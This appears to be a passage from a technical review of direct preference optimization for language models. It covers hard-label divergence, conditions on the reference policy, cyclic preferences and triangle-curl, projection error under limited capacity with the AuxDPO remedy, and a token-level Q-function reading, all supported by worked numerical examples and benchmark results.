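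Distillation guarantees a finite target, but the target's accuracy depends on the reward model. A reward model fitted to single labels stays finite because of regularisation, limited capacity or early stopping, so distillation moves the problem to a stage where developers can control it more easily. To allow for errors in the reward, Fisch and colleagues propose a pessimistic version, which maximises the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference across a set of plausible reward models. In practice, this adds a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which becomes large when the policy gives very low probability to responses that the reference produces often. Adding the same penalty to ordinary DPO also rules out the infinite solutions, because past a certain point, widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses barely lowers the DPO loss.

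They tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a separate "oracle" reward model to label the pairs and score the results. They built training sets of 30,000 examples in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Distillation, especially the pessimistic version, did about as well as earlier methods on unbiased data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. This supports using explicit reward models when the data contain a misleading pattern. It is less direct evidence about hard-label divergence, because the experiment varied the length bias and not the number of labels per pair.

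### Whether the equivalence depends on the reference

Yang and colleagues locate DPO's weakness in the reference policy. They claim that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one for every pair in the data. The RLHF optimum does this only when the reward gap, divided by β, outweighs the reference log odds against the chosen response:

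log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

Yang and colleagues argue that when this condition fails, DPO optimizes an advantage relative to the reference instead of agreement with human preferences. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that favour the chosen response more than the reference does but still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. As a policy moves through this region, the DPO loss falls and the gradient weakens, so training can stall there.

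The two-response example in which the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 0.1 directly tests the claim. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the condition fails, because log(0.1/0.9) is −2.2 and the right-hand side is −1. If the policy is tabular and labels follow Bradley–Terry, the DPO loss is lowest, at 0.58, at the RLHF optimum, where the better response has a probability of 23%. If training continued until the two responses were equally likely, the loss would rise to 0.70, slightly more than at the start.

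So the two minima coincide even though the condition fails, and both lie in the "undesirable" region. This agrees with a more general result by Azar and colleagues, who prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley–Terry reward loss has a minimiser and RLHF uses the reward fitted by that loss. Their proof doesn't require the reference to rank the responses in any particular way, or preferences to follow Bradley–Terry. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that DPO's substitution is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours.

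Their "if and only if" result depends on combining two kinds of data in one proof. To show that the condition is sufficient, they use Bradley–Terry probabilities, under which the RLHF optimum minimises the DPO loss. To show that it is necessary, they fix the label and observe that raising the chosen response's odds slightly above the RLHF optimum lowers the loss. With a fixed label, this holds for every pair, including those that meet the condition. For example, the condition holds if the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. The RLHF optimum then gives the better response a probability of 73%, but DPO on a single label still pushes that probability towards 100%.

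The claimed difference between the objectives therefore depends entirely on hard labels, and the condition on the reference does not predict when that difference occurs. The comparison is also uneven because it sets DPO trained on fixed labels against RLHF with the true reward. An unregularised reward model trained on the same fixed labels would diverge too.

Yang and colleagues make a more useful point about weak gradients. DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−u), which is 0.5 at the first update whatever the reference policy. Suppose the reference log odds of the chosen response are −47 and β = 0.1. By the time the two responses are equally likely, u is 4.7 and the weight has dropped to about 0.009. A training run of ordinary length may well end before the chosen response becomes the more likely one, even with a fixed label.

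Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs in a standard preference dataset failed their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference log odds had a standard deviation of about 47, probably largely because the responses differed in length, while the reward term (the reward gap divided by β) averaged only 0.20. The typical reward gap was therefore about 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap that small would mean that people prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time, so the rewards were probably not on a Bradley–Terry scale. But even a gap of 1 would shift the log odds by only 10, and many pairs would still fail.

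Their alternative, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a reward for making chosen responses more likely than rejected ones. The resulting loss is DPO's with a margin subtracted from u:

γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)).

With a large enough γ, CPO's optimum ranks the chosen response first in every pair. This guarantee also assumes fixed labels, because if two labelers disagree about a pair, no policy can rank both of their choices first. The margin is hard to take literally, because the probability of a response with hundreds of tokens is so small that its reciprocal would be far larger than every other term. The experiments set γ to 0.25, so they presumably rescale the margin.

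In the main comparison, CPO had a win rate of 32.6% on the instruction-following test Arena-Hard, against 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar test, the length-corrected win rates were 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO. The gap was wider when Yang and colleagues deliberately spoiled the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. On AlpacaEval 2, with a newer judge model, CPO scored between 24.3% and 27.6% and DPO between 15.5% and 17.2%.

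CPO thus seems to tolerate a poor reference much better, but another of their experiments casts doubt on the proposed reason. They trained a version of DPO that replaced every negative reference log odds with zero, so the loss no longer started from a preference for the rejected response. This version scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO with the same judge and an unspoiled reference. If negative log odds were the main problem, the change should have recovered more of CPO's gain.

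### Preferences that no score can represent

Plentiful labels remove the divergence, but the preferences they reveal may still not fit any set of rewards. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of misspecification. For any two responses to a prompt, let f(y, y′) be the log odds that people prefer y to y′. Under Bradley–Terry, f(y, y′) is the difference between two scores, so the log odds around any three responses must cancel:

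f(y_1, y_2) + f(y_2, y_3) + f(y_3, y_1) = 0.

The left-hand side is the curl of the triple. In the running example, the log odds of B over A, C over B and A over C are 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero. If people instead preferred C to A only 73% of the time, the curl would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. People would still usually prefer C to B, B to A and C to A, but no set of rewards would reproduce all three percentages.

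Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl as the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. It is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. They then bound the excess loss, meaning the amount by which the best available score-based predictor's loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every preference probability:

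excess loss ≤ (approximation error)/8 + (triangle-curl)/24.

The approximation error is the smallest mean squared error the network can achieve in matching the best-fitting score differences. A larger network can shrink this error towards zero but cannot reduce the triangle-curl, which depends only on people's preferences. The factor of 1/24 is the product of 1/3 and 1/8. The best-fitting score differences miss the true log odds by a mean squared error of one third of the triangle-curl, and this raises the logistic loss by at most one eighth of that squared error.

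The excess loss is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl if all the true and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. This restriction matters because the logistic loss is nearly flat when probabilities are close to zero or one, so large errors in log odds add little to the loss. Wills and colleagues exclude preferences of exactly 0% or 100%, where the log odds are infinite, so their theory covers structural conflicts among preferences but not hard-label divergence. Another theorem adds the error from using a finite sample of comparisons.

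Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Each log odds is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, so the curl is about 2.54, and no scores can fit all three preferences at once. If labelers compare the three pairs equally often, DPO minimizes its loss by giving every response an implicit reward of zero. Each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and loses 70% with the other, so when the rewards are equal, the gradients that raise and lower its score cancel. The loss is convex in the scores, so this point is the minimum. The trained policy is therefore the same as the reference policy, whatever β is.

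The bounds are fairly tight here. Triples with a repeated response have zero curl, and if the three responses are equally likely to be drawn, three independent draws are all different 2/9 of the time. The triangle-curl is therefore 2.54² × 2/9, or about 1.44. The actual excess loss is 0.055, between a lower bound of just under 0.022 and an upper bound of 0.060.

The solution also depends on which pairs labelers compare. If they never compare C with A, DPO can fit the other two preferences perfectly. Its scores then imply that people prefer A to C 84% of the time, although they actually prefer C to A 70% of the time.

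RLHF does not resolve the cycle either, because its reward model also assigns one score per response. Azar and colleagues' result implies that a reward model that can set each score freely would fit the same three equal rewards, so reinforcement learning would leave the reference policy unchanged.

Azar and colleagues also tried a partly cyclic example with four responses. The first beat the second 99% of the time, the second beat the third 75% of the time, and the third beat the first 75% of the time. The fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. They report that, at β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference. Their reference policy was uniform. If every pair is also equally common, DPO's exact optimum favours the fourth response, because the fitted scores then rank responses by total win rate, which is 2.25 for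 the fourth and 1.49 for the first. DPO's reported preference for the first response more likely reflects the sampled comparisons or the course of training.

### What a low loss implies about choices

Wills and colleagues relate logistic loss to a more direct criterion, contextual preference accuracy. This is the share of comparisons in which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other response's is higher under the policy than under the reference policy. Comparisons with an unchanged ratio count as half. They show that accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss). They describe this bound as a standard property of logistic loss, and their contribution is to apply it to DPO.

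In the 70% cycle, a predictor that judged each pair separately would be 70% accurate. DPO's solution leaves every ratio unchanged and is 50% accurate. The excess loss on pairs of different responses is 0.082, so the bound allows an accuracy shortfall of up to 41 percentage points, about twice the actual shortfall of 20.

The policy with the lowest DPO loss is not the most accurate one here. Raising A's score slightly and lowering C's slightly would make the policy agree with the majority on two of the three pairs, which gives an accuracy of 57%, but it would also increase the loss. Minimising logistic loss guarantees the best accuracy when the predictor can treat each pair separately, but this guarantee can fail when the predictions have to come from scores.

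Accuracy is measured relative to the reference policy, so even a policy with perfect accuracy can make the worse response more likely or lower the probabilities of both responses. Wills and colleagues do not treat accuracy as a measure of the quality of generated text. They also leave estimating triangle-curl from real data to future work, so their bounds do not yet show how much of DPO's loss on language-model preferences comes from this source.

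### Pooling the preferences of different people

Cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. Pooling consistent rankings can't produce a cycle in which all three majorities exceed two thirds, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. The 70% cycle would therefore require some people whose own preferences are cyclic.

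According to Wills and colleagues' summary, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, quantify the loss from combining the preferences of people who each follow a different Bradley–Terry model into a single policy or ranking. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how this loss depends on the features available to a reward model. A typical reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes a score from it, so two responses with the same embedding must receive the same score.

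Dong and colleagues split the excess loss exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the embedding distinguishes but that no score can reproduce. They bound the agreement cost from below using the same sum around a triangle that Wills and colleagues call the curl. They also extend the decomposition and the bound to DPO.

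Their example uses the two-thirds cycle above. If the embedding does not distinguish the first response from the third, the model must predict an even split between them. The preferences between the second response and these two also average to an even split, so a constant score fits them, and all of the excess loss is embedding loss. A richer embedding that separates all three responses removes the embedding loss, but the best scores are still equal because the preferences form a cycle, so all of the excess loss is now agreement cost. The total is about 0.057 per pair of different responses in both cases.

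In experiments on synthetic preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues found that larger embeddings had lower embedding loss but higher agreement cost, both for explicit rewards and for DPO's implicit ones. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, which they take as evidence of a trade-off. But a larger embedding that keeps all the information in a smaller one cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because the scoring function can ignore the extra detail. The rise in the total at larger sizes therefore suggests a problem with how the scores were fitted, such as limited data or incomplete optimisation. Greater capacity can turn embedding loss into agreement cost, but if the pooled preferences contain a cycle, some loss remains at every size.

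## When the model cannot represent the reward

DPO can learn the wrong policy when no setting of the network's parameters matches the reward behind people's preferences, even if those preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Hu and colleagues proved that limits on the policy can make DPO's solution differ from RLHF's. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out which policy DPO learns instead. They find that this policy can earn less reward than the reference policy, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

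Changing one weight in a real network shifts the probabilities of many responses to many prompts, so the network is not tabular. Gopalan points out in a talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (2025), that the network's implicit rewards can vary only as much as its parameters allow, and that even billions of parameters are far fewer than the possible responses.

A reward function can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for every combination of prompt and response. Each setting of the network's parameters gives one policy, and so one implicit reward in DPO. As the parameters vary, these implicit rewards form a surface with at most as many dimensions as the network has parameters. For a tabular policy, the surface includes every possible reward, up to shifts that depend only on the prompt, but for a real network it excludes almost all of them.

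### DPO as a weighted projection

Suppose people prefer the first response in a pair with probability p, and the policy's implicit rewards predict a probability of q. The pair's average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where H(p) is the entropy of the label and KL(p ‖ q) is the divergence between two coins with biases p and q. The entropy does not depend on the policy. If labelers compare each pair n times, with n varying from pair to pair, DPO therefore minimises

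Σ n KL(p ‖ q)

over all pairs. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection. From all the rewards on the surface, DPO picks the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, and a pair counts for more if labelers compared it more often.

If the true reward lies on the surface, the sum can reach zero, and DPO recovers the RLHF optimum regardless of the counts. Otherwise, a policy usually has to fit some pairs worse to fit others better, and the counts determine the trade-off. A richer network could remove this error, but not the error that arises when no score can represent the preferences.

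### A policy with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give a counterexample with one prompt and three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it is uniform. Raising θ moves probability from response 2, the best one, to response 1.

Up to a shared constant, the three implicit rewards are t, −t and 0, where t = βθ. Response 3 therefore always scores halfway between the other two, although its true reward is the lowest. Each pair calls for a different value of t:

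| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | Value of t that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 2t | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | t | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −t | −2 |

If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO sets t close to 1. The learned reward is then near (1, −1, 0), which ranks the best response last. At β = 10, θ is about 0.1. The probability of response 2 falls from 33% to 30%, the probability of response 1 rises to 37%, and the mean reward drops from 2 to about 1.97.

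RLHF with the true rewards moves θ in the opposite direction. Its best policy in the same one-parameter class has θ near −0.05, which raises the probability of response 2 to 35% and the mean reward to about 2.02. RLHF's exact solution can never have a lower mean reward than the reference policy. The reference belongs to the class and has zero KL penalty, so the solution's mean reward minus its KL penalty must be at least the reference's mean reward.

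The losses and gains are small because β = 10 keeps both policies close to the reference. With the same comparisons at β = 0.1, the DPO policy gives nearly all the probability to response 1 and has a mean reward of about 2. The RLHF optimum gives nearly all the probability to response 2 and has a mean reward of about 3.

RLHF does better here because its reward is not constrained by the policy's single parameter. If the reward model could only learn scores of the form (t, −t, 0), it would also learn scores near (1, −1, 0), and reinforcement learning would then move θ to about 0.1, as DPO does.

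### RLHF as a local step

To explain RLHF's solution for a general network, Gopalan and colleagues approximate its objective near the reference policy, whose parameters are θ_0. For a small change in the parameters, the mean reward changes in proportion to its gradient,

g = E[r(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)],

where the average runs over prompts and over responses from the reference policy. The KL penalty grows with the square of the change, as (β/2)(θ − θ_0)ᵀF(θ − θ_0). Here F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π_ref(y|x) times its own transpose. Setting the derivative of the approximate objective to zero gives

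θ = θ_0 + F⁻¹g/β.

This is a natural-gradient step, which measures distance by how much the policy changes instead of how much the parameters change. In the example, ∇log π_ref is 1, −1 and 0 for the three responses, so g = (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3, F = 2/3, and θ = −1/(2β), or −0.05 at β = 10.

Response 3's reward does not appear in the RLHF solution because, to first order, changing θ moves probability only between responses 1 and 2. But DPO has to fit every comparison that involves response 3, and doing so moves θ in the wrong direction.

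More generally, adding any function δ(x, y) to the reward leaves the local RLHF solution unchanged if

E[δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0.

For a tabular policy, only prompt-dependent shifts satisfy this condition. For a network with fewer parameters than possible responses, many more functions do.

The approximation relies on a large β, which keeps both methods' solutions near the reference. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for DPO, treating the surface as flat introduces an error of order 1/β in the implicit rewards if the log-probabilities have bounded gradients and curvature. In the example, the approximation works well at β = 10, where the exact RLHF solution is about −0.053. At β = 1, the exact solution is about −1.0, twice the approximate value of −0.5. Language-model training often uses a β of about 0.1, so the local analysis may describe it poorly.

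### How much the comparison counts matter

The counterexample requires a large imbalance in how often each pair of responses is compared. DPO moves θ the wrong way only if the number of comparisons between responses 1 and 3 exceeds twice the number between 1 and 2 plus about 1.65 times the number between 2 and 3. If the other two pairs are equally common, comparisons between 1 and 3 must make up at least 65% of the data. Drawing both responses from the uniform reference policy would make all three pairs equally common, and DPO would then set t to −0.43, close to the −0.5 of the local RLHF solution.

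This agreement has a general explanation. Gopalan and colleagues show that, among all rewards with the same local RLHF solution, DPO's linearised implicit reward has the smallest average square under the reference policy. It follows that RLHF also performs a projection, locally fitting the implicit reward to the true reward by least squares, with each response weighted by its reference probability. Drawing pairs of responses independently from the reference policy and minimising the squared errors in their reward differences gives the same fit. For small reward gaps, KL(p ‖ q) is about one eighth of that squared error. So when both responses come from the reference policy and the gaps are small, DPO and RLHF have nearly the same solution near the reference, however few parameters the policy has.

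Equal counts are therefore not a general remedy. Suppose the reference policy in the example has θ = 2, which gives the three responses probabilities of 87%, 2% and 12%. With equal counts and β = 1, DPO lowers θ, and most of the probability that response 1 loses goes to response 3, the worst one. The mean reward falls from 1.90 to 1.87. If the pairs were instead drawn from this reference, they would mostly compare responses 1 and 3, and DPO would raise θ, increasing the mean reward to 1.93.

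Large reward gaps can make DPO lower the mean reward even when the pairs come from the reference policy. Suppose a policy's only parameter raises or lowers the probability of three responses together against a fourth. The three have rewards of 5, −2 and −2, the fourth has 0, and the reference is uniform. The three average 0.33, so RLHF makes them more likely. But people prefer them to the fourth only 41% of the time on average, because the two with reward −2 usually lose and the other can win at most 100% of the time, however large its reward. DPO therefore makes the three less likely, which lowers the mean reward.

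### Extra variables that absorb the error

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary variable δ(x, y) to each response's implicit reward, which gives the loss another way to fit the comparisons. AuxDPO trains these variables together with the network under the condition E[δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0, so they can absorb only the parts of the reward that do not affect the local RLHF solution. After training, the developer discards the variables and keeps the policy.

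In the example, the condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same δ but leaves response 3's δ free. Response 3 no longer has to score halfway between the other two, so AuxDPO can fit all three pairs exactly. Matching the true difference of −1 between responses 1 and 2 then requires t = −0.5, whatever the counts are. Gopalan and colleagues prove that with a large enough β and unlimited data, AuxDPO gets within any chosen error of the RLHF solution.

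They trained the one-parameter policy with several methods on two sets of comparisons. The unbalanced set had 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3 and 5 for each other pair, while the balanced set had 10 for each pair. Besides DPO and IPO, they tried DPOP, which penalises DPO for lowering the probability of chosen responses. Their results for DPO and IPO match exact solutions at β = 1. With rewards of 2, 3 and 1, they were:

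| Method | θ, unbalanced | Mean reward, unbalanced | θ, balanced | Mean reward, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.43 | 2.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 1.97 | −0.10 | 2.03 |
| DPOP | 0.10 | 1.97 | – | – |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 2.20 | −0.50 | 2.20 |

IPO fails on the unbalanced data for the same reason as DPO. Its squared-error loss is also a projection weighted by the counts, and its bounded targets reduce the mistake without removing it. AuxDPO gives the same result on both datasets, as the theory predicts. However, it reaches the approximate RLHF solution rather than the exact one, which has a mean reward of about 2.42 at β = 1.

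### Tests on language models

Gopalan and colleagues also fine-tuned three language models and tested them on two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They turned these questions into pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with chosen and rejected responses. In the in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the transfer tests, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the benchmarks.

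They counted a pair as correct if the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the base model, with DPO first and AuxDPO second:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, in-domain | MMLU-Pro, transfer | RewardBench 2, in-domain | RewardBench 2, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 / 63.3 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 56.0 / 66.7 | 14.3 / 32.4 |
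| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6 / 45.8 | 6.3 / 12.5 | 77.2 / 86.4 | 14.1 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.1 / 61.8 | 11.3 / 22.2 | 55.1 / 65.3 | −8.2 / 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, and the largest gaps were in transfer to RewardBench 2. However, IPO did better than AuxDPO in transfer to MMLU-Pro with Llama-3.2-1B, gaining 14.6% compared with 12.5%.

AuxDPO also outperformed DPO when Llama-3.1-8B wrote answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The base model got 25.4% right. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO did worse than the base model in several subjects, including law, where accuracy fell from 27.3% to 23.6% with DPO but rose to 34.5% with AuxDPO. However, AuxDPO needed much more memory, about 82 GiB on most of the eight GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

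Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of each network they trained. They trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the layers, with 20 random seeds per setting, and tried training only the last layer or only a small set of added weights within it. They report that AuxDPO's advantage was significant in these last two settings, which fits the theory. But greater capacity did not remove the advantage, since it also appears in the table's results, which come from training every parameter.

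These results show that AuxDPO can help, but they are weaker evidence that it helps by correcting the projection. The theory assumes a known reward and Bradley–Terry preferences with unlimited data. On MMLU-Pro, the correct answer always wins, so no finite reward gap describes the preferences. The experiments also include no RLHF run, so they can't show whether AuxDPO moved these models closer to RLHF's solution.

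### From one parameter to billions

In the three-response example, a second parameter that adjusts response 3 separately would make the policy tabular, and the failure would disappear for any counts that connect all three responses. A language model falls between these cases because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, but usually far more than there are responses in its training data. The public UltraFeedback data has about 340,000 pairs, or at most 680,000 responses, while the largest model in these experiments has about 8 billion parameters.

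If the gradients ∇log π_ref(y|x) for the training responses are linearly independent, then under the linear approximation the network can give those responses any combination of implicit rewards. Unlike the one-parameter policy, it doesn't have to fit one training pair at the expense of another. The limits of the surface still affect how the network scores other responses, and they would affect the training responses too if the data covered enough prompts. But the counterexample is a poor basis for estimating the size of this effect, because its policy has only one parameter.

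The same count complicates the explanation of AuxDPO. If the gradients are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly on the training responses, so AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty on each small batch. They also add a term that pushes the auxiliary variables away from zero, and cap their size. Because similar responses can have nearly parallel gradients, some nonzero values may come close to satisfying the condition. The variables could also help in a simpler way, by accounting for part of each label so that the model doesn't have to fit it as closely.

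There is some evidence that the condition matters. For Llama-3.2-1B on in-domain MMLU-Pro, cutting the penalty's weight to a hundredth of its usual value reduced AuxDPO's gain from 45.8% to 39.3%, about the same as DPO's. Loosely constrained auxiliary variables were therefore not enough to produce the improvement. This supports keeping δ near the directions the theory identifies, although it doesn't show that the trained policy matches RLHF's.

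Larger networks should reduce the projection error, but theory gives little idea of how fast. Wills and colleagues bound the part of DPO's excess loss that comes from limited capacity, for networks that score prompts and responses represented as d-dimensional vectors. If the best-fitting score is smooth enough, this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to (depth × width)^(−4/d). With d = 1,000, a tenfold increase in depth times width lowers it by only about 0.9%. This is an upper bound, so real networks may improve much faster. The theorem also covers policies that have the closed form of the RLHF optimum, with the network's score as the reward, whereas an ordinary language model builds up a response's probability one token at a time.

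## Reading DPO token by token

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action, but a language model chooses one token at a time, and a long answer may be good apart from a single wrong number. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO again for individual tokens and concludes that a model trained on whole-response labels also learns how much each token contributed. This holds at the exact optimum, but with a finite set of labels, the division of credit among tokens remains largely undetermined.

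### Generation as a series of choices

In the token-level decision process, the state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. Appending a to s gives the next state, s′, and the process stops when the model produces an end-of-text token. Each token has a reward r(s, a), and these rewards add up to the response's reward r(x, y). In RLHF, the reward model usually scores only the finished response, so every token except the last has a reward of zero.

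Because token probabilities multiply, a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. This split is exact for any two language models, and recent methods such as *TLRS-DPO* (2026) still start from it. It turns the KL-regularised objective into a sum over tokens:

E[Σ_t (r(s_t, a_t) − β log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)))].

The soft value V(s) is the most that a policy can expect from state s onwards, counting both future rewards and future penalties. Once the response has ended, V is zero. The soft Q-function gives the value of choosing a particular token and then continuing optimally:

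Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′).

Choosing the next token is then the same problem as choosing a whole response, with Q in place of the reward. The closed-form optimum carries over, as Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, state compactly:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β),

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β).

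The value is "soft" because it lies between the average of Q under the reference policy and the largest Q. It is close to the largest Q when β is small and moves toward the average as β grows.

### Why the values cancel

Taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The difference Q − V is the token's advantage, which measures how far the value of choosing that token is above or below the value of the state in which the model chose it. At the optimum, each token's log-ratio multiplied by β therefore equals its advantage.

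When we add these terms along a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value of the prompt remains:

Σ_t β log(π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) = r(x, y) − V(x).

V(x) is the same quantity as β log Z(x) in the original derivation. Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so V(x) cancels and leaves the ordinary DPO loss. The token-level derivation changes the interpretation of DPO without changing the algorithm. It assumes that both responses run to their end and that each token determines the next state. The second assumption fails in multi-turn tasks where a user replies between turns.

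Rafailov and colleagues add β log π_ref(a|s) to the definition of Q, which gives β log π*(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities, then equal Q/β up to a constant that depends only on the prefix. This is what they mean when they call a language model a Q-function. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes the log-ratio as a soft Q-value, but the log-ratio gives the advantage.

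Every language model is optimal for some token reward, because we can use its own log-ratios as the reward. The Q-function reading therefore applies to badly trained models as much as to well-trained ones. Whether the implied reward matches what people want depends on the preference data and on how well training fits that data.

### A two-token example

Suppose every response consists of two tokens, each either "a" or "b". The reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and the final reward is ln 4, about 1.39, for "aa" and 0 for the other three responses.

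We can work backwards from the end. After a first "a", the second token leads to a reward of ln 4 or 0, so the soft value is ln(½ × 4 + ½ × 1) = ln 2.5, about 0.92. After a first "b", nothing earns a reward and the value is 0. The value at the start is ln(½ × 2.5 + ½ × 1) = ln 1.75, about 0.56. The optimal policy then looks like this:

| Choice | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Advantage |
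|---|---|---|---|
| First token "a" | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| First token "b" | 0.5 | 0.29 | −0.56 |
| "a" after "a" | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| "b" after "a" | 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| Either token after "b" | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The two tokens of "aa" receive credits of 0.36 and 0.47, which sum to 0.83, or ln 4 minus the start value of 0.56. The first "a" receives credit before any reward arrives because it makes the reward reachable. It receives the same 0.36 in "ab", which ends with no reward, and the second token has negative credit. After a first "b", the outcome is already settled, so neither possible second token receives any credit.

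### Many token rewards, one policy

The advantages in the table are not the rewards we started with, which gave nothing to the first token. Many token rewards lead to the same optimal policy. For any function Φ of the state that is zero at the end of a response, we can replace r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential-based reward shaping. The added terms cancel along a response, as the values did, so every response to a prompt gains or loses the same amount, Φ(x). The preferences between complete responses and the optimal policy therefore stay the same.

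In the example, setting Φ to ln 4 after a first "a" and to zero elsewhere moves the whole reward to the first token. The second "a" has a reward of 0, and a "b" after "a" has a reward of −1.39. Setting Φ = V gives the advantages. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent one member of each such family of token rewards, so restricting the reward to log-ratios does not rule out any Bradley–Terry preferences between complete responses.

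We therefore can't infer which token reward people had in mind from a policy that solves the problem exactly, though the policy does determine the log-ratios. The probabilities of all complete responses determine every token probability, because the probability of "a" after a given prefix is the total probability of responses that start with the prefix followed by "a", divided by the total probability of responses that start with the prefix. If comparisons determine the full distribution over responses, only one set of advantages is possible.

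### What whole-response labels leave open

Suppose instead that labelers compare only "aa" with "bb" and prefer "aa" 80% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a reward gap of ln 4. The DPO loss then requires "aa" to be four times as likely as "bb". All three of these policies satisfy it:

| Policy | Log-ratio of first "a" | Log-ratio of second "a" | Probability of "aa" | "ab" | "ba" | "bb" |
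|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All credit on the first token | 0.47 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All credit on the second token | 0 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The last two policies even agree on the probabilities of both compared responses. They split the credit in opposite ways, but their probabilities differ only for responses that nobody compared.

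Some pairs are more informative about individual tokens. When two responses share a prefix, the prefix's log-ratios cancel in the loss, so comparing "aa" with "ab" fixes the second token's probability at 0.80 but does not constrain the first. A language model uses the same parameters to score tokens in many contexts, so training on one pair also affects how credit is divided among tokens in others. This may produce a sensible split, but the loss does not guarantee one.

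### A derivation from regret

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, had already linked preferences to advantages, but by assuming that people compare regret, the amount by which each sequence of actions falls short of optimal behaviour. When the Bradley–Terry model is applied to sequences of actions, the usual assumption is that people compare summed rewards. In their example, a task gives a reward only at the goal. Two short clips that both miss the goal have equal summed rewards, but their regrets differ if one moves towards the goal and the other moves away.

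Negative regret is the sum of the advantages. In reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, the optimal advantage equals α log π*(a|s), where α is the weight on the bonus. Substituting this into the preference model gives a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs of sequences:

−log σ(Σ₊ γ^t α log π(a_t|s_t) − Σ₋ γ^t α log π(a_t|s_t)).

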